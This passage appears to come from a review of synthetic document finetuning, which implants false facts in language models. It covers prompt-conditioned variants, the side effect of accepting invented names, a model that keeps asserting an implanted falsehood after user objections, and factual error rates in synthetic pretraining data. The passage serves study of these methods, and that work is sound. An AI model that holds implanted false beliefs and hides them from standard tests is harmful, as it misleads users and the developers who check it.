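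They compared ordinary SDF with prompt-conditioned SDF. Ordinary SDF trained a separate model for each of 25 false facts, using 10,000 documents per fact. Prompt-conditioned SDF trained one model on nearly 500,000 documents about roughly a thousand facts, and put a prompt stating the relevant fact before each document. The aim was for this model to treat any fact stated in the same part of the prompt as true.

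| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented names | Average p(e), invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary SDF | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

After training on a single false fact, the models put the probability that an unfamiliar invented name was real at about one third on average, up from less than 1%. Their judgments of real things hardly changed, so the loss in accuracy came from accepting things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger also ran three common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the models' scores didn't drop, so a developer who relied on such tests would miss the damage.

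The reason may be that documents written for SDF often include invented researchers, institutes and studies to support the false claim, and the model trains on them as if they were real. It could learn that an unfamiliar name usually refers to something that exists. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, SDF would also make a model more willing to answer questions about made-up things, which is a common form of hallucination.

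The prompt-conditioned model kept most of its ability despite training on about 50 times as many documents. Its score of 0.842 is clearly better than 0.620, and its gap to the original model is small enough to be due to chance. But stating the fact in the prompt may not be the only reason. Sutradhar and Roger also mixed in documents about true facts, along with ordinary questions answered by the original model. In a separate comparison without the ordinary questions, the training also had a large effect on answers to prompts that stated no fact.

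The gentler, prompt-conditioned method also has a drawback for researchers who want the falsehood to last. When a user objected twice, the model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, a weaker result than with ordinary SDF.

Another way to limit the damage is to store the invented facts in weights that the developer later removes. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) first teaches a model the invented facts using a small set of added weights. It then trains a second set on the writing task and keeps only that one. Models trained this way on wholly fictitious long texts made fewer factual errors than models trained with FactTune. Training on the same data without the first stage gave the worst results in the comparison. GPT-4 wrote the data, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

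### Errors that nobody planned

Developers also train models on synthetic text because they are running out of good real text. They don't mean to include falsehoods, but the model that writes the text makes mistakes, and these aren't labeled either.

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They paired related documents from a collection of web text and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the second document of a pair from the first. They then used that model to write a large new collection, and trained a fresh model on both the real and synthetic text. They ran two experiments, one with 10 billion tokens of real text and one with 50 billion.

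A language model judged 10,000 documents from each experiment and found factual errors in 15.09% from the smaller experiment and 8.65% from the larger one. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a dissertation (Yang, 2026), repeats these figures and adds that real text contains fewer errors. The lower error rate at the larger scale is plausible because the model that wrote the documents had been trained on five times as much real text.

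With 10,000 documents, chance could move these figures by less than one percentage point, but the judge's mistakes could move them much further. If it misses 20% of the documents with errors and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true rates would be about 13.5% and 4.9%, and the larger experiment would have reduced errors by almost two thirds rather than less than half. The figures also count documents with errors, not the errors themselves, so a page with one wrong date counts as much as a page full of them.

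*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a higher rate from a much smaller check. A language model found clear factual errors in 11 of 40 synthetic answers used to train an advice model. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 43%, and no person checked the language model's verdicts.

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the errors didn't outweigh the benefits. Models trained on the additional synthetic text did better on general tests than models that saw the same real text 20 times. But these tests don't show whether the models also learned particular falsehoods from the synthetic documents.

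The results on SDF suggest that an error repeated across many documents is more worrying than an isolated one. If one document gives a wrong birth year for a chemist and no other repeats it, the model trained on them will probably not learn it. But if the model that writes the documents has learned something false, it can repeat the error in thousands of them, and they would then resemble a set written to implant it.

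Writing each document from a trusted source should make such errors rarer. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models entirely on synthetic text that started from Wikipedia articles. A model with 350 million parameters answered questions about 500 of the articles' subjects. Of the claims in its answers that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, 65.1% were supported. A model of the same size from another developer scored 59.3%, although it had trained on 140 times as much text. The test favoured the first model, because its training text had covered these subjects. When a document's source is known, a checker can also compare the two and reject unsupported claims before any model trains on them.
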